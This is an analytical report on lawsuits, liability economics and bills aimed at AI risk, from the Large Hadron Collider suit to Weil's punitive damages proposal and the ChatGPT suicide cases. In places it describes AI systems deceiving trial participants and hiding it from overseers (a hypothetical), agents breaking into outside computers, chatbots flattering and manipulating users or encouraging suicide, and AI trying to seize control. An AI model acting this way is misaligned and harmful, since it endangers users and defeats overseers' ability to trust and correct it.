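### The suit against the Large Hadron Collider

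One American court case closely resembled the teacher's. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer living in Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish writer, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator about to open near Geneva. They feared that its collisions could create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. They named the US Department of Energy, which had helped pay for the collider, and CERN, the European laboratory that built it. They mainly claimed that the US government had failed to write the environmental impact statement that federal law requires before major government projects.

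The district court dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* in September 2008 without deciding whether the collider was safe. It ruled that the collider was not a major federal action, because the US had contributed about $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no control over the project. Wagner appealed. In 2010, when the collider had been running at record energies for months, the appeals court ruled that he had no standing because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. It added that the "destruction of the earth" could not be attributed to the US government's failure to write a report on the European collider.

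*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), by the law professor Eric Johnson, asks what a judge should have done if the case had got further. The usual approach to a preliminary injunction, which stops the defendant while the case is pending, weighs the harm to each side. Judge Richard Posner wrote one version as a formula in 1986. The court should grant the order if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff from a wrongful refusal, and Hd is the harm to the defendant from a wrongful order. Suppose P is one in a million and a delay would cost the defendant $1 billion. The plaintiff then wins whenever Hp exceeds about $1,000 trillion. Nobody can say that the end of the world costs less than that, so almost any story about it would be enough to stop almost any project. Johnson concluded that ordinary injunction analysis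 "begins to unravel" at this point.

A judge can't simply ignore small probabilities, because the plaintiffs might be right. Nor can a judge simply trust the physicists, since most of them wanted the experiment to run. CERN's safety case had also changed. A 2003 report relied mainly on the theory that tiny black holes would evaporate, and by 2008 physicists had added the argument that dense stars survive constant bombardment by cosmic rays. Johnson thought a judge could examine how the assurances were produced without ruling on the physics, by asking whether the theory behind them was still changing, whether the calculations might contain mistakes, and whether the assessors had a stake in the result.

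The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues put the second of those questions into numbers at about the same time. If a safety argument might be flawed, the real risk is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the danger at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious error. If the danger would be one in ten thousand when the argument is wrong, the possibility of error alone adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the official figure. The one-in-ten-thousand figure is invented, so the calculation shows only that a tiny estimate is no more reliable than the argument behind it, not that the collider was dangerous.

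Johnson predicted that another case might soon put a judge in the position of saving the world. Wagner needed dissenting experts because CERN said the collider posed no danger, but in an AI case the teacher could quote the defendant. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs in San Francisco cite the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Such a quote would help the teacher show the size of the risk, but she would still face the rule that stopped Wagner, who lost before anyone weighed the evidence.

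### Plaintiffs who did get in on a risk

Federal courts have sometimes let people sue before an accident. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near two planned nuclear power stations challenged the federal law that capped the industry's liability for an accident. The Supreme Court held that they had standing because normal operation of the reactors would release small amounts of radiation and discharge warm water into nearby lakes. It accepted that the stations would probably not be built without the cap, and it did not decide whether fear of an accident would have been enough. The residents lost because the Court upheld the cap.

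To copy the lawsuit against the reactor liability cap, a plaintiff suing over AI risk would need a present side effect and a government decision that the dangerous project depended on. People who live beside data centres may already suffer from noise or exhaust from gas turbines. The government decision is harder to find, because frontier AI does not depend on any federal law the way reactors depended on the liability cap. A neighbour could sue the data centre's owner directly, but a judge would order quieter fans or cleaner turbines and would not stop the AI training.

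Other courts have accepted a statistical risk as the injury itself. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) concerned a rule that let farmers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. By the estimates before the court, each American's lifetime chance of getting a non-fatal skin cancer because of the rule was between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had nearly half a million members, so the court inferred that two to four of them would fall ill. That was enough for standing, although the group lost on the merits.

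In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), Michael Baur, who ate beef, sued to make the government ban food made from cattle too sick to walk, since they were more likely to carry mad cow disease. The appeals court let the case proceed although nobody had found the disease in an American cow; the government announced the first case a week later. The court ruled this way partly because the government's own agencies had described the risk from such cattle, and partly because the food safety laws Baur relied on exist to prevent this kind of harm.

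A court would not take Amodei's 25% at face value, even though it is 50,000 times the smaller of the two skin cancer risks. The skin cancer figures came from models built on measured rates of disease, and they isolated the effect of one rule. Amodei's number is a personal judgement about the whole future of AI, and "really, really badly" may not mean that any particular person dies. An AI plaintiff relying on *NRDC* would need an estimate of how much one company's decision adds to the danger. Under *Baur*, she would need an official finding of risk and a federal safety law under which to sue an agency.

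The court that decided *NRDC* soon narrowed the ruling. In 2007 Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote that plaintiffs must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase taken into account. In 2008 the court dismissed a challenge to a rule on tyre-pressure warnings because the plaintiff, the consumer group Public Citizen, could not meet this test. Public Citizen is now one of the four groups suing in San Francisco.

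### Stopping a nuisance before it happens

The San Francisco suit avoids the federal standing requirement because it was filed in state court under a state statute, California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. Two are attempts to build AI that improves itself and AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. The other three concern systems the companies release despite catastrophic risks, systems that hack into other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The groups also allege that these practices are a public nuisance, a wrong against the health or comfort of a community. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups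 base the nuisance claim on both past incidents and future harm.

Since 2004 the law has required a private plaintiff to show a loss of money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. That argument would probably fail in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case about the abortion pill mifepristone, that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". A year earlier, however, California's Supreme Court let a medical association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to a policy that threatened its mission. The court required that the spending not be for the lawsuit itself. The choice of court may therefore decide whether the case survives its first hearing.

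Judges can stop a nuisance before it does any damage, but they usually want proof that the harm is highly probable. Wilsonville, Illinois, won such a case in 1981 against a toxic waste landfill above an abandoned coal mine. State and federal regulators had approved the site, and it had not yet hurt anybody. Expert witnesses explained that the ground could sink and that the chemicals could leak, react and explode. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste, and the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order. One of its justices, Howard Ryan, would have gone further and required a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe.

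Ryan's rule would suit the San Francisco plaintiffs very well, but it comes from one judge's separate opinion in another state. They most need the kind of evidence the experts gave in Wilsonville, a specific account of how that site would cause that harm. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents got into outside computer systems are a start on such an account. They give much better support for an order against releasing agents that break into computers than for an order against building any stronger AI. According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the groups want no model more capable than the companies' best as of 12 November 2026 and no AI that conducts research on more capable AI by itself. Hetzscholdt considers the evidence of control problems substantial but thinks the groups wrongly assume that a system must be fully understood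 to be controlled. Engineers and doctors rely on many things they cannot fully predict.

California judges have also been wary of extending nuisance law to technology companies. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a state appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over children's mental health. Meta and Google are defendants in that case too. Unlike the AI plaintiffs, the school districts alleged harm that had already occurred. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the San Francisco case by 13 November.

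State officials, who don't need an injury of their own to sue, are asking for similar orders. Claims Journal reports that in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the motion is still pending. Private plaintiffs have sued over the opposite complaint. They say that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI down, potentially harming paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Their suit may be no stronger on its merits than one over a fear of dying, but courts more easily recognise a subscriber's overpayment as an injury.

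### Outside the United States

English courts can also grant an injunction against a feared wrong, traditionally if the claimant proves that the danger is imminent and the damage would be substantial. But they are no more willing to award damages for exposure without illness. In 2007 Britain's highest court refused damages to workers with pleural plaques, harmless scars that asbestos leaves around the lungs. Two years later Scotland's parliament passed a law allowing such claims there.

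Some European courts have gone much further where the defendant is a government. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions because human rights law requires the state to protect its citizens from a known danger. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights allowed an association of older Swiss women to bring a climate claim, but found that the four individual women who sued with it were not affected enough to qualify as victims. Claims against companies have been less successful. The same year, a Dutch appeals court ruled that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions but overturned an order to cut them by 45%.

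A German woman also asked her country's Constitutional Court to make the government act against the collider. The court rejected her complaint in 2010, reasoning that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from explaining coherently how the experiment could cause it. An AI plaintiff might do better on that point, since governments and developers have published such explanations themselves.

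### No claim, no documents

A plaintiff who cannot get past these rules never sees the company's files. In federal court, discovery normally starts only after the two sides meet to plan it, and judges often postpone it while they consider a motion to dismiss. One federal rule allows people to take testimony before a suit is filed, but its purpose is to preserve evidence that might otherwise be lost, such as a dying witness's account. Judges do not let people use it to find out whether they have a case.

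This can become circular. In *Clapper*, only the government knew whether it had intercepted the plaintiffs' calls. During the argument, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge in private. The majority refused, because the plaintiffs had to prove their standing and the government did not have to disprove it. A little over three months after the ruling, newspapers began publishing documents on how the surveillance worked, leaked by Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor. The teacher is in a similar position. The best evidence that a model is dangerous may be in the developer's unpublished test results, and she would need standing before she could ask for them.

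California's rules are looser. A plaintiff there can send written questions to a defendant ten days after serving the complaint, although the companies can ask the judge to put the questions on hold until the court rules on whether the claim is valid. Getting past that ruling could help the groups in San Francisco considerably even if they never win the freeze, because they could then demand internal safety assessments, as Minnesota did after its fraud claims survived.

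Healthy plaintiffs would still have little to trade in a settlement. The tobacco companies paid and gave up control of their files to end claims that could have cost them far more. A healthy person who fears a catastrophe has no damages claim to give up and cannot easily sign away the claims of future victims. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a nationwide settlement meant to cover people exposed to asbestos, many of them not yet ill. The same representatives could not bargain both for the sick, who wanted generous payments at once, and for the healthy, who needed money to be left for later.

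## Why damages fail when the loss is too large to pay

After a catastrophe, the rules that keep the Ohio schoolteacher out of court would no longer protect the company. Survivors would have real injuries, and if they could trace the harm to one developer, they could sue it for everything they had lost. But the developer would not have enough money to pay them. Because it would know this in advance, it would have less reason to prevent the disaster.

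### Shavell's argument

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 exactly like one that would cost $30,000, because nobody can collect more than $30,000 from them.

Suppose a firm takes care that costs x, and that an accident with probability p(x) would cause a loss of L. More care makes the accident less likely. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

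x + p(x) × L

A firm that expects to pay for the whole loss would choose the same level of care. A firm whose assets, y, are smaller than L minimises x + p(x) × y. Each dollar of care reduces this firm's expected payment by less than it reduces the expected harm, so the firm spends too little on care. It may also take up an activity it should have avoided. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

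The effect is much larger for a catastrophe. Suppose an AI developer has assets of $200 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. These numbers are invented, but the loss is not absurdly large. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

Suppose a firm worth $200 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year. The firm can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is 0.001 × $200 billion, or $0.2 billion a year. A precaution that cost $1 billion a year and halved the risk would save society $5 billion a year but save the firm only $0.1 billion, so a firm that cared only about money would not take it. If the catastrophe happened, the victims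 would recover two cents for each dollar they lost.

The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $2 trillion to lose. Investors valued Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than that in 2025, so the problem is less severe for some developers than for others. But after a disaster of that size, Alphabet's shares would be worth far less.

The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts treated the $1 billion precaution as reasonable care, taking it would free the firm from liability and save it the full $200 million. That is still too little to justify the precaution, although one costing $150 million would now be worth taking. Shavell found more generally that limited assets distort a firm's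 decisions about care less under negligence than under strict liability.

Shavell also found a weakness in each possible remedy. A minimum asset requirement would shut out firms that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case. Making shareholders or parent companies pay helps only if those owners have money and control over the firm. Regulators could set safety rules directly, but only if they understood the technology well enough. Compulsory insurance works when insurers can see how careful a customer is, but Shavell (2005) warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it weakens the incentive to take care when they cannot.

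Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible firm could not. If five firms had $200 billion each, victims could collect up to $1 trillion, a tenth of the hypothetical loss. Halving one firm's risk would save the five firms a combined $0.5 billion a year, still less than the precaution costs. The stronger part of the argument is that each firm would have a reason to watch the others. Because a firm might grow careless if it expected its rivals to pay, Friedman suggests that in most cases the rivals should owe nothing until the responsible firm has run out of money.

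### Collecting the money before the catastrophe

Law professor Gabriel Weil addresses the same problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts should make developers pay before a catastrophe happens, by adding its expected cost to the damages in smaller accidents that reveal the same danger.

The proposal begins with strict liability, which US courts already apply to blasting and a few other activities that stay dangerous however careful people are. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that the negligence test is too narrow. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, they would probably ask whether an AI company had followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built the model at all. Since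 nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, a victim might be unable to identify a precaution the company failed to take. Shavell's result in favour of negligence may not help much here for the same reason, since it depends on a court knowing what the right precaution was.

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, so that a more cautious party has to approve each release.

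The most unusual part of Weil's proposal is the punitive damages. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

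Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the money among plaintiffs:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive award and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. EP, an elasticity, measures how much the precautions that would have prevented this injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if halving the injury would also halve the risk, and 0.2 if it would cut the risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity across all the injuries.

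Suppose half of the $10 million in the clinical trial went to people the system had deceived, with an elasticity of 1, and half to people whose files it had misplaced, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. The deceived group would share $2 billion × 0.5 × (1 / 0.6) ≈ $1.67 billion, and the others would share about $0.33 billion, so the company has the most reason to prevent the injuries that resemble the catastrophe.

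In the clinical trial example, an award of $2 billion matches the risk only if a lawsuit was certain when the company released the system. If the chance of a lawsuit was 1 in 10, the company would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The formula corrects for this if CT is the harm expected at the time of release. CT would then be $1 million instead of $10 million, and the total award would rise to $20 billion. But Weil also suggests that juries could add up the harm the system actually did, which would again make the expected payment too low.

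Punitive damages of this kind would also give plaintiffs access to more documents. N depends on what the company knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the system. The company's internal estimates of catastrophic risk would therefore be relevant evidence in an ordinary injury case, and a patient with a $100,000 claim could request files that the schoolteacher cannot get.

### How often the smaller cases must come

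The invented developer described earlier has $200 billion in assets and creates $10 billion a year in expected catastrophic harm. Let q be the chance in any year that a smaller case reaches court and ends in a punitive award. For the firm to expect to pay $10 billion a year, the award must be $10 billion divided by q. The firm can pay that only if it is $200 billion or less, so q must be at least 5%.

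| Yearly chance of a smaller case (q) | Award needed | Most the firm can pay | Expected payment a year | Yearly saving if the firm halves the catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 5% | $200 billion | $200 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $200 billion | $2 billion | None |
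| 0.1% | $10 trillion | $200 billion | $0.2 billion | None |

The last column assumes that the precaution leaves q unchanged. In the first three rows, the firm would spend $1 billion to save $5 billion. At a q of 1%, halving the risk lowers the award needed from $1 trillion to $500 billion. The firm can't pay either amount, so the precaution saves it nothing, and Shavell's problem recurs with the punitive award.

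A smaller company would need far more frequent cases. In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil estimated that liability policies cover at most about $10 billion. A developer that could pay only that much would have to expect such a case every year.

### Would the courts allow it?

Under existing law, plaintiffs can usually win punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. The US Supreme Court has also held that due process limits the size of these damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it threw out a punitive award of $145 million in a case with $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. The punitive award in Weil's clinical trial is 200 times the compensation.

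Some precedent supports Weil. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's fraudulent scheme could have cost the victim millions if it had worked. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a case brought by a smoker's widow, the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, as nearly everyone who would die in Weil's hypothetical catastrophe would be.

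In the interview with Filan, Weil called the change to punitive damages a heavy lift and did not expect courts to make it. Shavell and fellow economist Mitchell Polinsky had already argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. If only one victim in four wins, for instance, the damages should be four times the harm. Courts did not adopt that rule either. Weil puts more hope in legislatures, which could drop the malice requirement and warn companies in advance what they might owe. A statute would answer the objection that companies had no notice, but it is much less clear how it would get around *Williams*.

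### Can a jury put a number on it?

Someone would also have to estimate N. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts to improvise their estimates and the results to vary widely, and thinks companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Trout would rather have the government charge each developer a fee based on a survey of experts. The fee would not depend on a smaller accident happening first, but it would still require an estimate of the risk.

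Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. Experts could test whether a model can cause a particular kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. When Filan pressed Weil on whether juries could manage this, Weil answered that their estimates need not be accurate, as long as they err in both directions and roughly track the risk.

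Jury errors do not cancel out when an award can exceed what the defendant can pay. Suppose q is 10%, so the right award is $100 billion. One jury in four believes the plaintiffs' expert and awards $400 billion, and the other three award nothing. The average award is still $100 billion, but the firm can pay only $200 billion, so it pays $50 billion on average.

State wrongful death laws create another problem, which Weil raised in the interview. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can recover the value of the life to the person who died. If a catastrophe killed everyone quickly, no survivors would be left with losses, so the damages would logically be zero. Weil doubts that a court would go that far, but would like legislatures to change the rule.

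### Suppressing the small accidents

A company could also remove the small failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. The formula removes the incentive to do this up to a point. If the invented firm cuts q from 10% to 5%, the award doubles and the firm saves nothing. But if it cuts q to 1%, its expected payment falls from $10 billion to $2 billion a year while the risk of catastrophe stays the same. It would save $8 billion by removing the small failures and only $5 billion by halving the risk. Weil acknowledged to Filan that companies might eliminate the compensable cases without solving the underlying problem. Giving more weight to the elasticities would help only if juries could measure them.

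The small accidents might also never happen. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that the scheme would not work for catastrophes unlikely to give any warning. Filan worried that very capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil thought that some would fail in less harmful ways first, for example by trying to take control and being caught. The threat deters companies as long as they expect such cases, so if it worked perfectly there might never be one. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 suggest that smaller failures do occur, but the scheme also needs victims who are willing to sue.

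### What legislators have taken up

No court appears to have awarded punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen, and legislators have so far been more interested in strict liability. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make a developer liable when its AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the system was at fault. In Weil's example, a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent does so by stealing strangers' identities. In March 2025 a state senate committee recommended holding the bill for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025).

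The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) revived the idea in the state's lower house on 27 February 2026, but without an insurance requirement or punitive damages. A developer would escape liability by showing that its system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. Weil's talk at Harvard the same day still included all three parts of the proposal, according to Harvard College's event notice (2026).

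The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill for states in July 2026. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable once an AI model had caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, severe disruption to critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage. Victims could collect the whole sum from any developer that had contributed to the model. The institute argues in its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the companies. The bill would help most with losses that a developer can pay. The invented firm could cover a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, but after a $10 trillion loss victims would collect about 2%, even though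 the bill would make their case easier to win.

An Illinois bill would move the law in the opposite direction. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers from suits over harms of about the same size if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. If the invented firm met those conditions, its expected liability for the catastrophe would fall from $0.2 billion a year to zero.

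## What the chatbot injury lawsuits are putting on record

Weil's plan to charge developers in advance for a catastrophe depends on cases over smaller injuries reaching court first. Families have begun to bring such cases, alleging that chatbots encouraged people to kill themselves, fed their delusions or gave them deadly advice. Unlike the schoolteacher in Ohio, these plaintiffs have suffered an injury, and if the courts let their claims proceed, they can demand the companies' internal documents.

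### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to invented characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, she alleges that the conversations were sexually explicit and that the chatbot seemed to treat suicide as normal when her son mentioned it.

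Her lawyers could gather some of their evidence by using the product, without a court order. A smoker's lawyer could learn much less about a tobacco company by buying its cigarettes. Meetali Jain, one of her lawyers, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that she logged in after Sewell's death and found several characters based on him, which any user could talk to.

Character.AI asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output as speech and that users have a right to receive it. In May 2025 she let most of the claims go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that she had rejected the free-speech argument. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reported more narrowly that Conway let the company raise its users' rights but was not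 prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. She also treated the app as a product, because Garcia objected to specific design features.

Conway is a trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow her ruling. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review it.

### From eight suits to 33

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first suit of this kind against OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died. Seven more followed on 6 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged OpenAI had released its model GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it flattered and psychologically manipulated users. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48.

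ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) counted 13 product liability suits against AI companies as of 7 November 2025, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined the eight OpenAI cases with four newer ones into a single proceeding, No. 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December.

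That count leaves out several cases in federal courts. Seven families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI in April. The estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself is suing separately from the mother's estate. In April, the federal judge in the son's case refused to pause it because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the same claims, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. That ruling decided only where the case would proceed, and OpenAI could still win.

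The range of injuries has also widened. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) reported that the parents of a 19-year-old student sued in May over a fatal overdose, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "drug coach". On 14 October lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law (2026), Jain's organisation, described three of them. One is over the suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, and two are by adults who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic. Later that month a Chinese couple sued over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported their claim that the chatbot had drawn up a schedule for reducing her medication.

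The proceeding has moved slowly. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) barred discovery motions and further challenges to the claims until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported combining the cases, while the Raines opposed it, perhaps because their case was furthest ahead. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had taken over and appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December, the two sides were still disputing whether product liability law applies to ChatGPT.

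### The claims and the defences

The families' main claims are defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Under California law, a plaintiff can prove a design defective by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or by showing that the design caused the injury. In the second case, the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, which it can hardly do without producing its tests and design records. In their petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers blamed features including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike expressions of empathy, and a tendency to agree with whatever the user feels.

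A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew, or could have known, about the danger. Four of the first eight cases also rely on a rule that treats breaking a safety law as negligence, and the petition cites California's laws on manslaughter and assisted suicide.

OpenAI's most far-reaching defence is that ChatGPT is a service, and strict product liability applies only to products. The negligence claims would survive even if OpenAI won on this point, so National Law Review goes too far in considering such a win dispositive. The companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. It fits badly here because the chatbot's words come from its maker, not from another user.

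A further defence is that nobody could have foreseen a particular user's actions. A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported the company's reply that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. That argument is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the police (Michigan Public, 2026).

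OpenAI also blames other causes. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it argued that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. A California law in force since January 2026 stops developers from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation.

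### Transcripts in place of death rates

The tobacco plaintiffs had strong statistics about smokers in general but had trouble proving what caused one person's cancer. The chatbot plaintiffs have the opposite problem. They lack comparable statistics about users in general, but they can often read exactly what the chatbot told the person who died. Cigarette companies had no dated record of a customer's symptoms, but the Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages about self-harm, according to AI Directory.

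Proving that chatbots raise the suicide rate would need a comparison like Doll and Hill's. The petition put ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so if the users were typical of the population, roughly 9,500 would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Thirty-three lawsuits, some of which don't involve a death, can't show whether the true number is higher. Distress may also lead people to talk to chatbots more, and Doll and Hill were able to rule out that kind of reversed cause and effect for smoking.

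The companies hold data that could show whether chatbots harm users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 700 million users the petition cites, that is about a million people a week. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed any of them, but OpenAI, unlike outsiders, could compare its heaviest users with its lightest.

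Victims who never used the chatbot don't have the transcript. Suzanne Adams, 83, was killed by her son in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full conversations. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would probably, like Adams, be harmed by a system that somebody else was using.

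### What the plaintiffs could obtain

National Law Review expects the plaintiffs to ask for safety evaluations, records of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), product plans and any document about known risks. The Raines' lawyers say they will prove that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). That claim makes GPT-4o's release schedule and any staff objections relevant.

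Copyright suits against OpenAI give some idea of how much a court will make an AI company hand over to plaintiffs. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered the company to give newspapers 20 million anonymised conversations, overriding its objection that this threatened users' privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill says a strict confidentiality order keeps the logs from the public. In an earlier case, authors asked for documents on models still in development. Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* records OpenAI's objection that these were irrelevant and burdensome to produce.

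A suicide case gives plaintiffs even weaker grounds for requesting research on biological weapons or loss of control. The next table lists the papers the chatbot plaintiffs could plausibly demand. Its entries are judgements about relevance, because Schulman has not had to decide most of these points.

| Internal papers | Could an injured user demand them? | Possible bearing on a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
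| GPT-4o's release schedule | Yes, to support the claim of a rushed launch | Whether managers shortened other safety tests too |
| Staff warnings and the replies | Yes, if they concern harm to users | Whether managers will delay a release when staff object |
| Flags on users' messages | Yes, to show what the company knew | How the company might treat a user planning a mass attack |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | Probably only where they affected the schedule | Direct |
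| Research on loss of control | Probably not | Direct |
| Plans for future models | Only if the design at issue continues in them | Direct |

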